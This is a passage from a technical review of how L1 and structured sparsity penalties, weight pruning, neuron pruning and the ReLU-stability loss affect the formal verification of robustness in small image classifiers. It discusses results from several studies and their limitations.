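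Fracastoro and colleagues reached a similar result with three network designs and three datasets. Their penalized masks matched iterative magnitude pruning at moderate sparsity and beat it at high sparsity, most clearly on ResNet-20. But they gave every method only three rounds. To reach 5% of the weights in three rounds, magnitude pruning must delete about 63% of the remaining weights each time instead of the usual 20%, and iterative pruning is meant to avoid such large cuts.

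Dogariu (2023), in *An End-to-End Network Pruning Pipeline with Sparsity Enforcement*, trained a small MNIST network with or without penalized masks, pruned it once by magnitude, and trained it again. With 10% of the weights left, accuracy was 97.0% with the masks and 88.9% without. With 1% left, it was 88.9% with the masks and 11.4% without, the latter no better than guessing. The baseline without masks looks weak, though, because networks pruned before any training scored 97.3% with 10% of their weights.

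However, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining* reports that iterative magnitude pruning with a good retraining schedule outperformed much more complex methods that build sparsity into training, while using less computation. Together, these results favour penalized masks at extreme sparsity. At moderate sparsity, the retraining schedule may matter more than the penalty.

### The 2021 comparison on adversarially trained networks

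*Adversarial Robust Model Compression using In-Train Pruning* (Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of pruning during training with pruning after it, for networks that must withstand attacks. The method it proposes learns masks during adversarial training and penalizes the number of multiplications above a chosen target. The penalty vanishes once the network meets the target, which gives more control over the final size than a plain L1 penalty does. The post-training method took an adversarially trained network, searched for the best share to delete in each layer, deleted the smallest channels or weights, and fine-tuned on attacked images.

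The table shows CIFAR-10 results for networks with a target of 30% of the original operations. In each cell, the first number is standard accuracy and the second is accuracy under a 20-step attack with an epsilon of 8/255.

| Network | Unit removed | Pruned after training | Pruned during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Weights | 79.08% / 40.35% | 78.43% / 38.59% |
| ResNet-20 | Channels | 66.97% / 33.89% | 72.88% / 34.33% |
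| ResNet-56 | Weights | 83.94% / 41.04% | 83.21% / 38.64% |
| ResNet-56 | Channels | 74.75% / 36.95% | 83.40% / 36.89% |

When whole channels were removed, pruning during training kept more standard accuracy than pruning after training, by 5.91 points on ResNet-20 and 8.65 points on ResNet-56. When single weights were removed, pruning after training did slightly better on both measures. This fits the two-weight example, since a network that loses whole channels has to shift more of its computation to the remaining weights.

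Some of Vemparala and colleagues' results show a difference in robustness between the two approaches, although they describe it as similar. When ResNet-56 kept half of its operations, channel pruning after training gave 41.78% accuracy under attack, and pruning during training gave 36.78%. The network pruned during training could adjust its masks and weights together from epoch 20 to epoch 240, while the one pruned after training had 30 epochs of fine-tuning. The extra time may explain some of the advantage in standard accuracy from pruning during training. The study measured robustness only by attack, so its robustness figures are upper limits on what a verifier could have proved.

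## Adding an L1 penalty to adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues wanted to train networks that were robust and whose robustness a verifier could prove quickly. They could not tell from accuracy under attack whether a penalty made a network easier to verify, so they ran a complete verifier on every network they trained and reported the effect of each change separately.

### The network, the changes and the verifier

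Their standard network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, a layer of 100 neurons and an output layer. It has 4,804 ReLUs for MNIST and 6,244 for CIFAR-10, whose images are larger. They trained every network adversarially, for 70 epochs on MNIST and 250 on CIFAR-10, and raised the attack's radius gradually over the first half of training.

They added an L1 penalty to adversarial training, with a strength of 2e-5 on MNIST and 1e-5 on CIFAR-10. These were the highest values they found that did not hurt standard accuracy. They also set every weight with an absolute value below 1e-3 to zero.

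Their third change replaces ReLUs that rarely switch. If fewer than 10% of training images turned a ReLU on, they replaced it with the constant 0, and if fewer than 10% left it off, they replaced it with the identity, y = z. This alters the network's output on the minority of images that had switched the ReLU the other way, but the verifier no longer needs an integer variable for that neuron.

Xiao and colleagues used the verifier by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake. It first builds a mixed-integer program by computing bounds for each ReLU, starting with interval arithmetic and solving linear programs only for ReLUs that the intervals leave undecided. Gurobi, a commercial solver, then searches for a counterexample. Xiao and colleagues allowed 120 seconds per image for this search, on eight processor cores.

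### The MNIST results at epsilon 0.1

Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The last three columns are averages per image.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Build time | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,517.9 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| L1 penalty added | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505.3 | 79 s | 22.0 s |
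| Small weights deleted | 98.99% | 89.13% | 502.7 | 19 s | 11.7 s |
| Rarely switching ReLUs replaced | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278.2 | 9.6 s | 6.4 s |

The network trained with adversarial training alone was so slow to verify that Xiao and colleagues checked only the first 100 test images, allowing an hour for each. The verifier proved 19 of them robust and timed out on 77. The network was probably not much less robust than the other three, since its accuracy under a 40-step attack was 95.04%, compared with 95.12% to 95.38% for the others.

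The L1 penalty lowered standard accuracy by 0.17 points and reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by two thirds. Smaller weights produce narrower intervals, which is a more likely reason for this reduction than exact zeros. Exact zeros probably contributed little, since gradient descent rarely reaches them. The build time also fell, presumably because interval arithmetic could show that more neurons were stable without a linear program.

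Deleting the small weights hardly changed the number of unstable ReLUs, but it cut the build time by three quarters and the average solve time by almost half. One would expect this if the zeros mainly made the linear programs smaller. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake suggest that deleting small weights also helps because a mix of very small and very large coefficients can cause numerical problems for the solver.

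Replacing the rarely switching ReLUs removed 45% of the remaining unstable ones. Verified accuracy rose by another 2.45 points, and standard accuracy fell by 0.05.

The average solve times count each image that reaches the time limit as 120 seconds. With the L1 penalty alone, the verifier timed out on 13.8% of the images, which account for about 17 seconds of the 22-second average. On the images the verifier settled, the average fell from about 6 seconds with the penalty alone to 5 seconds after the small weights were removed and 3 seconds after the ReLU replacement. Most of the improvement in the last two steps therefore came from images that no longer timed out.

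Verification times in the first row can't be compared with the rest because the time limit per image was thirty times longer. Under the 120-second limit used for the other rows, the first average could not have exceeded 120 seconds, so the ratio of 2,970 to 22 does not show that the penalty made verification 135 times faster. The sample of 100 images also leaves the 19% uncertain by about 8 points either way. Neither problem threatens the main finding, since the unpenalized network ended up 63 points behind even with the longer limit.

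### What the order of the steps leaves open

Xiao and colleagues reported the effect of deleting small weights after training with a penalty, 7 points of verified accuracy, but not the effect of deleting them without a penalty. The order of the steps also favours the penalty, because it came first and so gets credit for any gain that either step alone could have produced.

A cut-off of 0.001 might have removed few weights from an unpenalized network. A fairer test of post-training pruning would be to remove as many weights from it as were removed from the penalized network, starting with the smallest, and then fine-tune it.

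The experiment closest to the missing row used a different MNIST network, with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, that Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues had produced by certified training. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and scaled up the remaining weights to keep the layer's sum of absolute weights the same. They did not retrain the network, and they allowed 1,200 seconds per image.

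| First-layer weights deleted | Output-layer weights deleted | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy | Refuted or misclassified | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 95.82% | 69.19% | 14.36% | 312 s |
| 50% | 25% | 95.78% | 74.75% | 14.60% | 196 s |
| 80% | 25% | 95.78% | 81.74% | 15.03% | 70 s |
| 90% | 25% | 95.07% | 81.24% | 17.97% | 22 s |

Deletion can substantially raise verified accuracy without an added L1 penalty. Deletion of up to 80% raised it by 12.6 points and barely lowered standard accuracy. The rescaling keeps the average width of the first layer's intervals about the same, so narrower intervals in that layer cannot explain the gain, although skipping the rescaling made little difference. At 90%, the verifier was even faster but found more counterexamples, and verified accuracy began to fall.

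This experiment does not settle which method is better, because its network is smaller than the convolutional one and certified training had already made it easier to verify. It does show that the 63-point gain in the table for Xiao and colleagues' network does not measure how much better a penalty works than pruning.

### Why adversarial training already acts like an L1 penalty

All four networks in the first table had adversarial training, which itself pushes weights towards zero. A linear model shows why. Let the model compute the score w·x + b and predict class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 otherwise. For an image x of class y, define the margin as

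m = y(w·x + b),

which is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker adds a perturbation d, with every entry between −epsilon and epsilon, and the margin changes by the sum of y·w_i·d_i over all inputs i. The attacker can minimise each term separately by choosing d_i = −epsilon·y·sign(w_i), which makes the term −epsilon·|w_i|. The worst margin is therefore

m − epsilon·‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Adversarial training has to keep this worst margin large, so it rewards a small L1 norm. Since epsilon·‖w‖₁ is also the radius of a first-layer neuron's interval, adversarial training of a linear model works directly against wide bounds.

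Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this for logistic regression, where the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). They pointed out that the norm is inside the loss, whereas an ordinary L1 penalty is added to it. The loss rises with the norm at a rate of epsilon·p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class on the attacked image. At an epsilon of 0.1, this rate is 0.05 when the worst margin is 0 but only about 0.00025 when the worst margin is 6. The pressure on the weights therefore fades as the model becomes confident, while an added penalty's pressure stays constant.

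*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes the same effect over the course of training. Early in training, the model fits badly, so the loss is nearly linear in the margin and adversarial training behaves as if the L1 penalty were added to the loss. With a medium epsilon, this phase lasts for much of training.

For linear regression, the match can be exact. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that the worst squared error on a data point is (|y − w·x| + epsilon·‖w‖₁)². It also proves that adversarial training has the same solution as the Lasso, which is L1-penalized regression, if the outputs are positive, the inputs are centred and the weights are small enough. On a medical dataset with ten variables, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights, including zeros, across a range of strengths.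 They can differ outside those conditions. With more weights than data points, for example, adversarial training fits the data perfectly for every epsilon below a threshold, while the Lasso does so only as its penalty approaches zero.

Xiao and colleagues call adversarial training and an L1 penalty equivalent for linear networks, which is too strong for a classifier with a logistic loss. For deep networks, they rely on the observation that adversarially trained models often have many layers with sparse weights. This effect is limited, since nearly a third of the ReLUs were unstable in the first row of their table. Adversarial training discourages changes in the network's output, but hidden neurons can still switch on and off as long as the changes cancel later in the network.

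The overlap also affects how strong an added penalty can be. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained a network on MNIST with an epsilon of 0.25, but even an L1 penalty of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the training error above 5%. The penalty treats every neuron as if an attacker could push it to its worst value independently, which a single perturbation usually can't do. Xiao and colleagues chose a strength of 0.00002, which is 5,000 times smaller than their epsilon.

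It is unclear how much adversarial training stabilizes neurons without an L1 penalty. The adversarially trained networks of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, which had many provably stable neurons, were also trained with L1 penalties. One of them had the same convolutional design as Xiao and colleagues' network but a penalty about 80 to 160 times stronger. It had 546 unstable ReLUs, compared with 505 in the penalized row above and 1,518 without a penalty.

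### A loss that rewards stable neurons

A sparsity penalty increases stability only as a side effect. Xiao and colleagues therefore added a term that targets it directly. The bounds l and u of a stable neuron have the same sign, so one could reward the product sign(u)·sign(l). This function is flat almost everywhere, however, and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. They replaced it with a smooth version, the ReLU-stability loss:

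−tanh(1 + u·l).

Tanh rises from −1 to 1. When both bounds are far from zero on the same side, u·l is large and the loss is close to −1. When they are far from zero on opposite sides, u·l is very negative and the loss is close to +1. Training sums this loss over all neurons and multiplies the total by a chosen weight.

The loss is steepest at u·l = −1, where its slope with respect to the product is −1. At u·l = 0 the slope is −0.42, so the loss still pushes a neuron that has just become stable further from zero. At u·l = −5 the slope is only about −0.001, so the loss has almost no effect on a neuron with very wide bounds. Something else has to keep the bounds reasonably narrow, and the L1 penalty may have done that here.

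The bounds come from interval arithmetic, since solving linear programs at every training step would take far too long. These bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, so the loss penalizes every unstable neuron and also some that are already stable.

The next table compares networks that had all the earlier changes with networks that also had the stability loss. In each cell, the value without the stability loss comes first.

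| Dataset, epsilon | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% / 98.68% | 95.12% / 95.13% | 91.58% / 94.33% | 6.43 s / 0.49 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% / 98.10% | 93.14% / 93.14% | 86.45% / 89.79% | 9.41 s / 1.13 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% / 97.33% | 91.64% / 92.05% | 77.99% / 80.68% | 11.80 s / 2.78 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% / 61.12% | 51.58% / 49.92% | 45.53% / 45.93% | 21.75 s / 13.50 s |
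| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% / 40.45% | 31.28% / 26.78% | 7.09% / 20.27% | 82.91 s / 22.33 s |

On MNIST, the loss made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered standard accuracy by less than half a point. At an epsilon of 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs fell from 278 to 101, and the verifier timed out on only 0.05% of the images. With about four times as much weight on the loss, verification was 65 times faster than without it, and standard accuracy was a full point lower.

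The drawbacks were much greater on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, verified accuracy nearly tripled, but standard accuracy fell by more than 10 points. The network probably became less robust as well. With the loss, the verifier found enough counterexamples to show that at most 22.74% of the images were both correctly classified and robust. Without it, the verifier ran out of time so often that the true figure could be anywhere between 7.09% and 31.28%. Unstable ReLUs fell from 666 to 54, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more than that.

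Larger networks were harder to verify even with the stability loss. Xiao and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers, and at an epsilon of 0.3 on MNIST it withstood attacks on 93.25% of images, slightly more than the small network. But its verified accuracy was only 59.60%, against 80.68% for the small one. They also report that some images took a long time to verify despite having few unstable neurons, so neither sparsity nor stability fully predicts how long the solver takes.

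Certified training was already a strong alternative. Xiao and colleagues call their MNIST results at 0.2 and 0.3 the best so far, but their own comparison lists 82.00% at 0.3 for a method by Matthew Mirman and colleagues, who tested 500 images. On CIFAR-10, the same method reached 35.20% at a radius just below 8/255, with a standard accuracy of 54.20%.

### Later tests of the method

These figures were obtained with 2018 verifiers. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used α,β-CROWN, with the same 120-second limit, on two MNIST networks of about the same size. With the same kind of adversarial training as Xiao and colleagues used, verified accuracy at an epsilon of 0.1 was 95.0% and 93.0%, and the average image took about five seconds. Part of the improvement may come from training, because Liu and colleagues trained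 against a radius of 0.3. Even so, a small network no longer needs an L1 penalty to be verifiable at an epsilon of 0.1.

The difficulty returns at larger radii, where the stability loss did badly. The table shows verified accuracy for the smaller of the two networks, trained at a radius of 0.3 in every case.

| Training method | Epsilon 0.1 | Epsilon 0.2 | Epsilon 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 95.0% | 86.7% | 35.5% |
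| ReLU-stability loss | 96.4% | 79.0% | 7.0% |
| Neuron behaviour consistency | 97.2% | 92.2% | 60.1% |

Liu and colleagues' own method, neuron behaviour consistency, rewards each layer for producing similar values on an image and its attacked copy, so it needs no bounds. They criticise the stability loss for depending on bounds that shift when the radius changes. That dependence cannot fully explain the stability loss's poor results, since it did worst at the radius used in training.

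The 7.0% is also hard to reconcile with the 80.68% that Xiao and colleagues reported at the same radius. Liu and colleagues treat the earlier pruning steps as optional and mention no L1 penalty for this baseline. If they left these out, the interval bounds may have been so wide that the stability loss was nearly flat. Only 2.4% of the neurons in Liu and colleagues' network were stable at 0.3, compared with about 97% in Xiao and colleagues' network with the penalty and both pruning steps but no stability loss. This is indirect evidence that the simpler changes accounted for much of Xiao and colleagues' result, though the two groups' training also differed in other ways.

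In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues got better results in a broader test of the stability loss, using six ways of estimating bounds and three modern verifiers. They chose radii at which proofs and counterexamples were about equally common, because most queries in the 2022 verification competition were easy. Without reducing standard accuracy, the stability loss let verifiers solve up to 5.92 times as many queries, and in one case made verification 14 times faster. On a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, it raised the share of stable neurons by 55 percentage points.

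The gain was small on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where most neurons were stable from the start. The estimator with the tightest bounds made training more than five times slower, and estimators that needed less computation gave the best results.

Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, object that methods of this kind verify a modified network instead of the original. This matters most when someone needs a proof about a network they already have. Their verifier leaves the network unchanged and looks for neurons that become stable during the search. Fixing one neuron as on or off leaves a smaller region of inputs, and other neurons may be stable throughout that region. With this technique, parallel search and restarts, their verifier solved 12 times as many problems as the one they started from.

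## Penalty, weight pruning and neuron pruning compared on the same small networks

Xiao and colleagues did not test pruning without a penalty, so their figures do not show what pruning can do alone. Guidotti and colleagues did, in a 2020 study that applied a penalty, weight pruning and neuron pruning to the same networks. That study is probably still the most direct comparison of the two approaches.

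### Four versions of each network

Both of their networks are fully connected, with three hidden layers. The smaller one has 64, 32 and 16 hidden neurons, or 112 in total, and the larger one has twice as many in each layer. They trained both on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each network came in four versions:

- **Baseline:** ordinary training, with nothing removed.
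- **Penalty only:** training with the network-slimming penalty, which acts on one scale per neuron, with nothing removed.
- **Weight pruning:** ordinary training, after which the weights with the smallest absolute values become zero.
- **Neuron pruning:** the penalty-only network without the neurons that have the smallest scales.

Three settings, called strongest, middle and weakest here, fix how strong the penalty is and how much the pruning removes.

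Each query tests whether one image is robust at an epsilon of 0.1, and counts as solved if the verifier proves robustness or finds a counterexample. Each network had about 20 queries, with a limit of 600 seconds of processor time per query. Three verifiers attempted them. MIPVerify is the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake. Marabou turns the query into a set of constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them all. ERAN starts from over-approximated bounds, and ran as a complete verifier in this part of the study.

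### Queries solved and accuracy lost

ERAN solved the most queries overall. The table shows its results for the smaller network on MNIST.

| Version | Setting | Standard accuracy | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 98.2% | 0 |
| Penalty only | Strongest | 96.1% | 20 |
| Weight pruning | Strongest | 98.2% | 14 |
| Neuron pruning | Strongest | 95.1% | 20 |
| Penalty only | Middle | 98.4% | 1 |
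| Weight pruning | Middle | 98.3% | 7 |
| Neuron pruning | Middle | 97.5% | 17 |

At the strongest setting, the penalty alone was enough for ERAN to solve every query, so removing neurons afterwards only lowered accuracy by another point. At the middle setting, ERAN solved one query with the penalty alone and 16 more after neurons were removed. Results from only one of these settings would therefore mislead a reader about which step matters.

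Neuron pruning led to more solved queries than weight pruning at both settings, but it also reduced accuracy more. At the strongest setting, it raised the error rate from 1.8% to 4.9%, while weight pruning left it unchanged. It is fairer to compare the strongest weight pruning (98.2% accuracy, 14 of 20 queries solved) with the middle neuron pruning (97.5%, 17 solved). Neuron pruning's advantage is small in this comparison, with three more queries solved but accuracy 0.7 points lower.

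The case for neuron pruning is stronger on the larger network. Each cell of the next table gives the number of queries ERAN solved on MNIST, then the number on Fashion-MNIST.

| Network | Setting | Penalty only | Weight pruning | Neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Strongest | 20 / 20 | 14 / 19 | 20 / 20 |
| Smaller | Middle | 1 / 0 | 7 / 5 | 17 / 20 |
| Smaller | Weakest | 1 / 0 | 1 / 3 | 7 / 4 |
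| Larger | Strongest | 20 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 20 |
| Larger | Middle | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Larger | Weakest | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

On the larger network, ERAN solved no queries after weight pruning on either dataset. Only the strongest penalty made this network tractable, with or without removing neurons. The best result was on the smaller network with Fashion-MNIST at the middle setting, where ERAN solved all 20 queries after neuron pruning and the network's accuracy was 88.5%, against 89.4% for the baseline.

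### Why the penalty alone can be enough

Guidotti and colleagues attribute these results to the number of integer variables. The penalty-only and neuron-pruned networks required fewer than a quarter as many integer variables as the baseline. For a network with 112 hidden neurons, that means at most 28, which reduces the worst case from 2^112 combinations to 2^28, or about 270 million. A solver rarely has to check more than a small share of these.

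In *Verification of Neural Networks for Safety and Security-critical Domains*, Guidotti (2022) looks back on the study and attributes the success of neuron pruning to the removal of whole neurons, along with their ReLUs. This can't be the full explanation. The penalty-only network kept all its neurons and still had few integer variables, so most of those neurons must have been stable.

This can happen because of the batch normalization scales. After batch normalization, a neuron's pre-activation is its normalized value n times the scale gamma, plus the shift beta. Suppose n can lie between −20 and 20 for the images in the region, and beta is 0.1. With a gamma of 0.001, the pre-activation lies in [0.08, 0.12] and the neuron is stable, so deleting it saves no branching. With a gamma of 0.1, the interval is [−1.9, 2.1] and the neuron is unstable. Deleting it removes an integer variable, but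 also a neuron the network was using.

This would account for both settings. A strong penalty pushes many scales so close to zero that their neurons are stable before any are deleted. A moderate penalty mainly marks which neurons to delete, and deleting them provides the remaining gain in verifiability. The accuracy figures are consistent with this, since the middle penalty alone did not hurt accuracy and the deletion that followed lowered it by 0.9 points.

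Weight pruning has no comparable way to remove neurons, especially in the first layer, where each neuron has 784 incoming weights. Yet weight pruning still increased the number of queries ERAN solved from 0 to 14, which suggests that it narrowed intervals or made the linear programs much smaller. We can't determine which from the number of solved queries alone.

### When the solver fails numerically

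The ranking of the methods depends on the verifier. The table gives the MNIST results at the strongest setting, with the smaller network first in each cell. An asterisk marks results affected by solver failures.

| Version | Marabou | MIPVerify | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Penalty only | 0\* / 0\* | 15\* / 17\* | 20 / 20 |
| Weight pruning | 8 / 9 | 5\* / 0 | 14 / 0 |
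| Neuron pruning | 18 / 18 | 16\* / 14\* | 20 / 19 |

Removing neurons after training with the penalty did not increase the number of queries ERAN solved, but it raised Marabou's number from 0 to 18 on both networks. Weight pruning helped on the larger network only with Marabou, which solved 9 queries about the pruned network, while the other two verifiers solved none.

Marabou's zeros for the penalty-only networks are probably a poor measure of how hard the queries were. Solvers for linear programs work with about 16 significant digits, and some systems of equations magnify small errors. For example, the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1, but changing the last number to 2.0002 moves the solution to x = 0, y = 2. The condition number of a matrix measures how strongly it can magnify errors. According to Gurobi (2023), the company that makes the solver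 of that name, when the condition number is large, rounding errors can make the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programs, take a wrong step, fail to find a step, or take far too many steps.

Networks trained with a penalty but not pruned are a likely source of such trouble. Gradient descent leaves scales close to zero instead of exactly at zero, so once the normalization layers are merged into the weights, some neurons have weights thousands or millions of times smaller than their neighbours'. Deleting those neurons removes the tiny coefficients. The asterisks in the full results fit this explanation. Of the 13 marked results, nine belong to penalty-only networks, three to neuron-pruned networks and one to a weight-pruned network.

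If that is right, pruning after a penalty helps partly by removing scales that were already negligible. Measuring the penalty alone would require first setting those scales to exactly zero, then checking that the network's outputs haven't changed. Guidotti and colleagues' penalty-only results with Marabou are not a fair measure of the penalty's effect, and their results with MIPVerify may be too low as well.

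### An incomplete verifier reverses the order

Guidotti and colleagues also timed an incomplete verifier. It took 0.23 seconds on the weight-pruned network, 0.40 seconds on the neuron-pruned network and 1.38 seconds on the penalty-only network, which ERAN had been able to verify without pruning.

An incomplete verifier never branches, so having fewer integer variables helps it much less than it helps a complete verifier. Its running time depends mostly on the amount of arithmetic in each layer. A penalty alone doesn't reduce that arithmetic, because the network keeps all its neurons and weights, and multiplying by a small weight takes as long as multiplying by a large one. Both kinds of pruning reduce it, and weight pruning can do so even when no whole neuron can be removed.

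It is less clear why weight pruning should be faster than neuron pruning. About 95% of the smaller network's weights connect the 784 pixels to the 64 neurons in the first hidden layer. Deleting half of those neurons would remove as many of these weights as deleting half of the weights one by one, and neuron pruning would also remove both rows and columns from the next layer's weight matrix. Which method is faster must therefore depend on how much each one removed and from which layers. Weight pruning was faster in all six comparisons on MNIST, but in only two of the six on Fashion-MNIST.

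The difference of 0.17 seconds per image is also too small to matter when choosing a training method. An incomplete verifier can return "unknown" as quickly as it returns a proof, so the share of images proved matters far more to its users than the time taken.

### The combinations nobody tested

The study covers four of the six combinations of training (with or without the penalty) and pruning (none, weights or neurons). It includes no networks with neurons pruned after ordinary training, and none with single weights pruned after penalized training. The neuron-pruned networks therefore differ from the weight-pruned ones in both training and pruning, so their advantage could come from the penalty, from the removal of whole neurons, or from both together.

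Lastruccio and colleagues come closest to this comparison. On more than 1,000 networks, they tested weight pruning, neuron pruning by magnitude (deleting the neurons whose incoming weights have the smallest sum of absolute values), and structured perspective regularization (a penalty that pushes whole neurons to zero). All three methods cut the time a solver took to optimise over the network by one to four orders of magnitude, and the gains were larger for networks that were more complex to begin with.

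Weight pruning and the structured penalty gave most of the best trade-offs between accuracy and solving time, while plain neuron pruning seldom did. The structured penalty was most useful on the largest networks, where it made the problem solvable at the mildest sparsity Lastruccio and colleagues tried. This suggests that the advantage reported by Guidotti and colleagues came more from the penalty than from removing whole neurons. The evidence is indirect because an optimisation problem usually covers the network's entire input range, while a robustness query covers a small box around one image, in which many more neurons can be stable. Lastruccio and colleagues also found that the best method and sparsity can vary by application.

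The structured penalty comes from a group that tested it on robustness queries. Cacciola, Frangioni and Lodi (2023), in *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks for Constraints Learning*, start from the problem one would ideally solve, in which a variable y is 1 if the network keeps a neuron and 0 if not. Let ‖W‖ be the length of the vector of the neuron's incoming weights, that is, the square root of the sum of their squares. The ideal penalty would charge alpha·‖W‖² for the size of the weights and (1 − alpha)·y for keeping the neuron. Training can't handle a variable that jumps between 0 and 1, so y may take any value in between, and the first charge is divided by y:

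alpha·‖W‖²/y + (1 − alpha)·y.

At y = 1 nothing has changed. For smaller y, the division makes it expensive to have large weights on a neuron that is only partly kept. The sum is smallest at y = √(alpha/(1 − alpha))·‖W‖, and inserting this value gives the penalty

2·√(alpha·(1 − alpha))·‖W‖.

This holds while y is at most 1 and no single weight is too large for y. For small weights, the penalty is proportional to ‖W‖, so it has a kink where all the weights are zero. This kink can hold all of a neuron's weights at zero together, whereas the L1 penalty's kink holds a single weight at zero. Once the weights are large enough for y to reach 1, the penalty becomes alpha·‖W‖² + (1 − alpha), a squared penalty plus a constant.

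Cacciola and colleagues trained MNIST networks with this penalty, deleted the neurons whose weights had all fallen below a threshold, and fine-tuned the rest for ten epochs without the penalty. Gurobi then searched for a counterexample within a distance bound of 5, considering only the wrong class with the highest score. They repeated each experiment three times, with a limit of 1,800 seconds. The table gives the average accuracy, and the average time where every run finished.

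| Hidden layers | Neurons before and after | Accuracy before and after | Solving time before | Solving time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 | 100, 72–82 | 97.4%, 97.7% | 14.5 s | 3.1 s |
| 2 of 100 | 200, 141–149 | 97.9%, 98.0% | 37.8 s | 16.4 s |
| 2 of 200 | 400, 199–201 | 98.0%, 98.0% | 782 s, two timeouts | 23.8 s |
| 6 of 100 | 600, 302–357 | 97.7%, 97.4% | 475 s, 818 s, one timeout | 118 s |

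None of the queries that Gurobi settled at this bound had a counterexample, so the gains here are in proving that properties hold. These gains may not require pruning. After pruning, the network with two layers of 200 had about 200 neurons left, as many as the unpruned network with two layers of 100. Gurobi took 24 seconds on the pruned network and 38 seconds on the unpruned one, and their accuracies differ by 0.1 points. Training a narrower network from the start would therefore have given most of the improvement over the original 400-neuron network. Guidotti and colleagues did not include a network trained from scratch at the pruned size, which would have been a useful fifth version.

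Cacciola and colleagues argue that removing neurons suits an integer solver better than removing weights. Removing neurons eliminates variables and keeps the problem in a form that Gurobi can detect as a neural network, which lets it tighten its bounds, while scattered zeros might hide that structure. However, they report no results for weight-pruned networks, and Lastruccio and colleagues' results show that scattered zeros can speed up a solver considerably.

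*Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (Pham, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares weight pruning with neuron pruning, without a sparsity penalty, on 160 queries about small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks. The goal was to find counterexamples to the dense network by searching a pruned copy, and deleting the smallest individual weights worked best. This search works better when the copy behaves like the original, so neuron pruning could do worse at it and still produce a network that is itself easier to verify.

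### Solved queries are not verified accuracy

The study does not report how many of the solved queries were proofs. Many may have been counterexamples, because the networks were trained without adversarial attacks and 0.1 is a large radius for such networks. The result of 20 out of 20 for the strongest penalty therefore shows that ERAN could answer every query within ten minutes, but not whether the penalty made the network more or less robust.

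Success rates measured on only 20 queries are also imprecise. If ERAN solves 14 of 20, its true success rate on similar images could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The choice of images could easily explain a difference between 17 and 14 solved queries, but not one between 0 and 20. The case for neuron pruning is stronger because the same pattern recurs across three verifiers, two datasets, two networks and three settings. In these 36 comparisons with weight pruning, the verifiers solved more queries on the neuron-pruned network in 22 and fewer in one. In the other 13, they solved none on either network.

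Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment. *NeVer 2.0* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2020) presents a tool that trains, prunes and verifies networks, and describes its test of the tool as replicating the earlier set-up. But it reuses the earlier study's results table, crediting the figures to that study in the caption, so it adds no new evidence. In 2022, Guidotti still listed pruning for larger networks as future work. The target was YOLO, an object detector with 109 convolutional layers, whereas the benchmarks of the 2021 verification competition had 11.

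Part of the group has since worked on the verifier's successor, NeVer2. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes it as a complete verifier that handles only feed-forward networks with ReLUs.

### Ten seeds instead of one

Each count in Guidotti and colleagues' tables seems to come from a single trained network. Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed might have given a different count. Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, measured how much the seed matters for weight pruning. They trained ten small residual networks per dataset, each from its own seed, and pruned each one at eight ratios from 10% to 80% of the convolutional weights. They then retrained each pruned network until it reached a fixed standard accuracy, 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on a NASA dataset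 of Mars images that may or may not show frost. This made accuracy nearly equal across all the versions, which removes one of the difficulties in the earlier study.

The verifier was α,β-CROWN, with a time limit of five minutes per image. The table shows how many of 100 images it proved robust, as the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds.

| Weights deleted | MNIST, epsilon 0.007 | Mars frost, epsilon 0.0003 |
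|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 77.3 ± 6.0 |
| 20% | 41.6 ± 26.8 | 77.6 ± 7.4 |
| 40% | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 79.8 ± 3.6 |
| 60% | 44.2 ± 27.2 | 80.1 ± 4.7 |
| 70% | 33.6 ± 26.7 | 82.1 ± 2.1 |
| 80% | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 |

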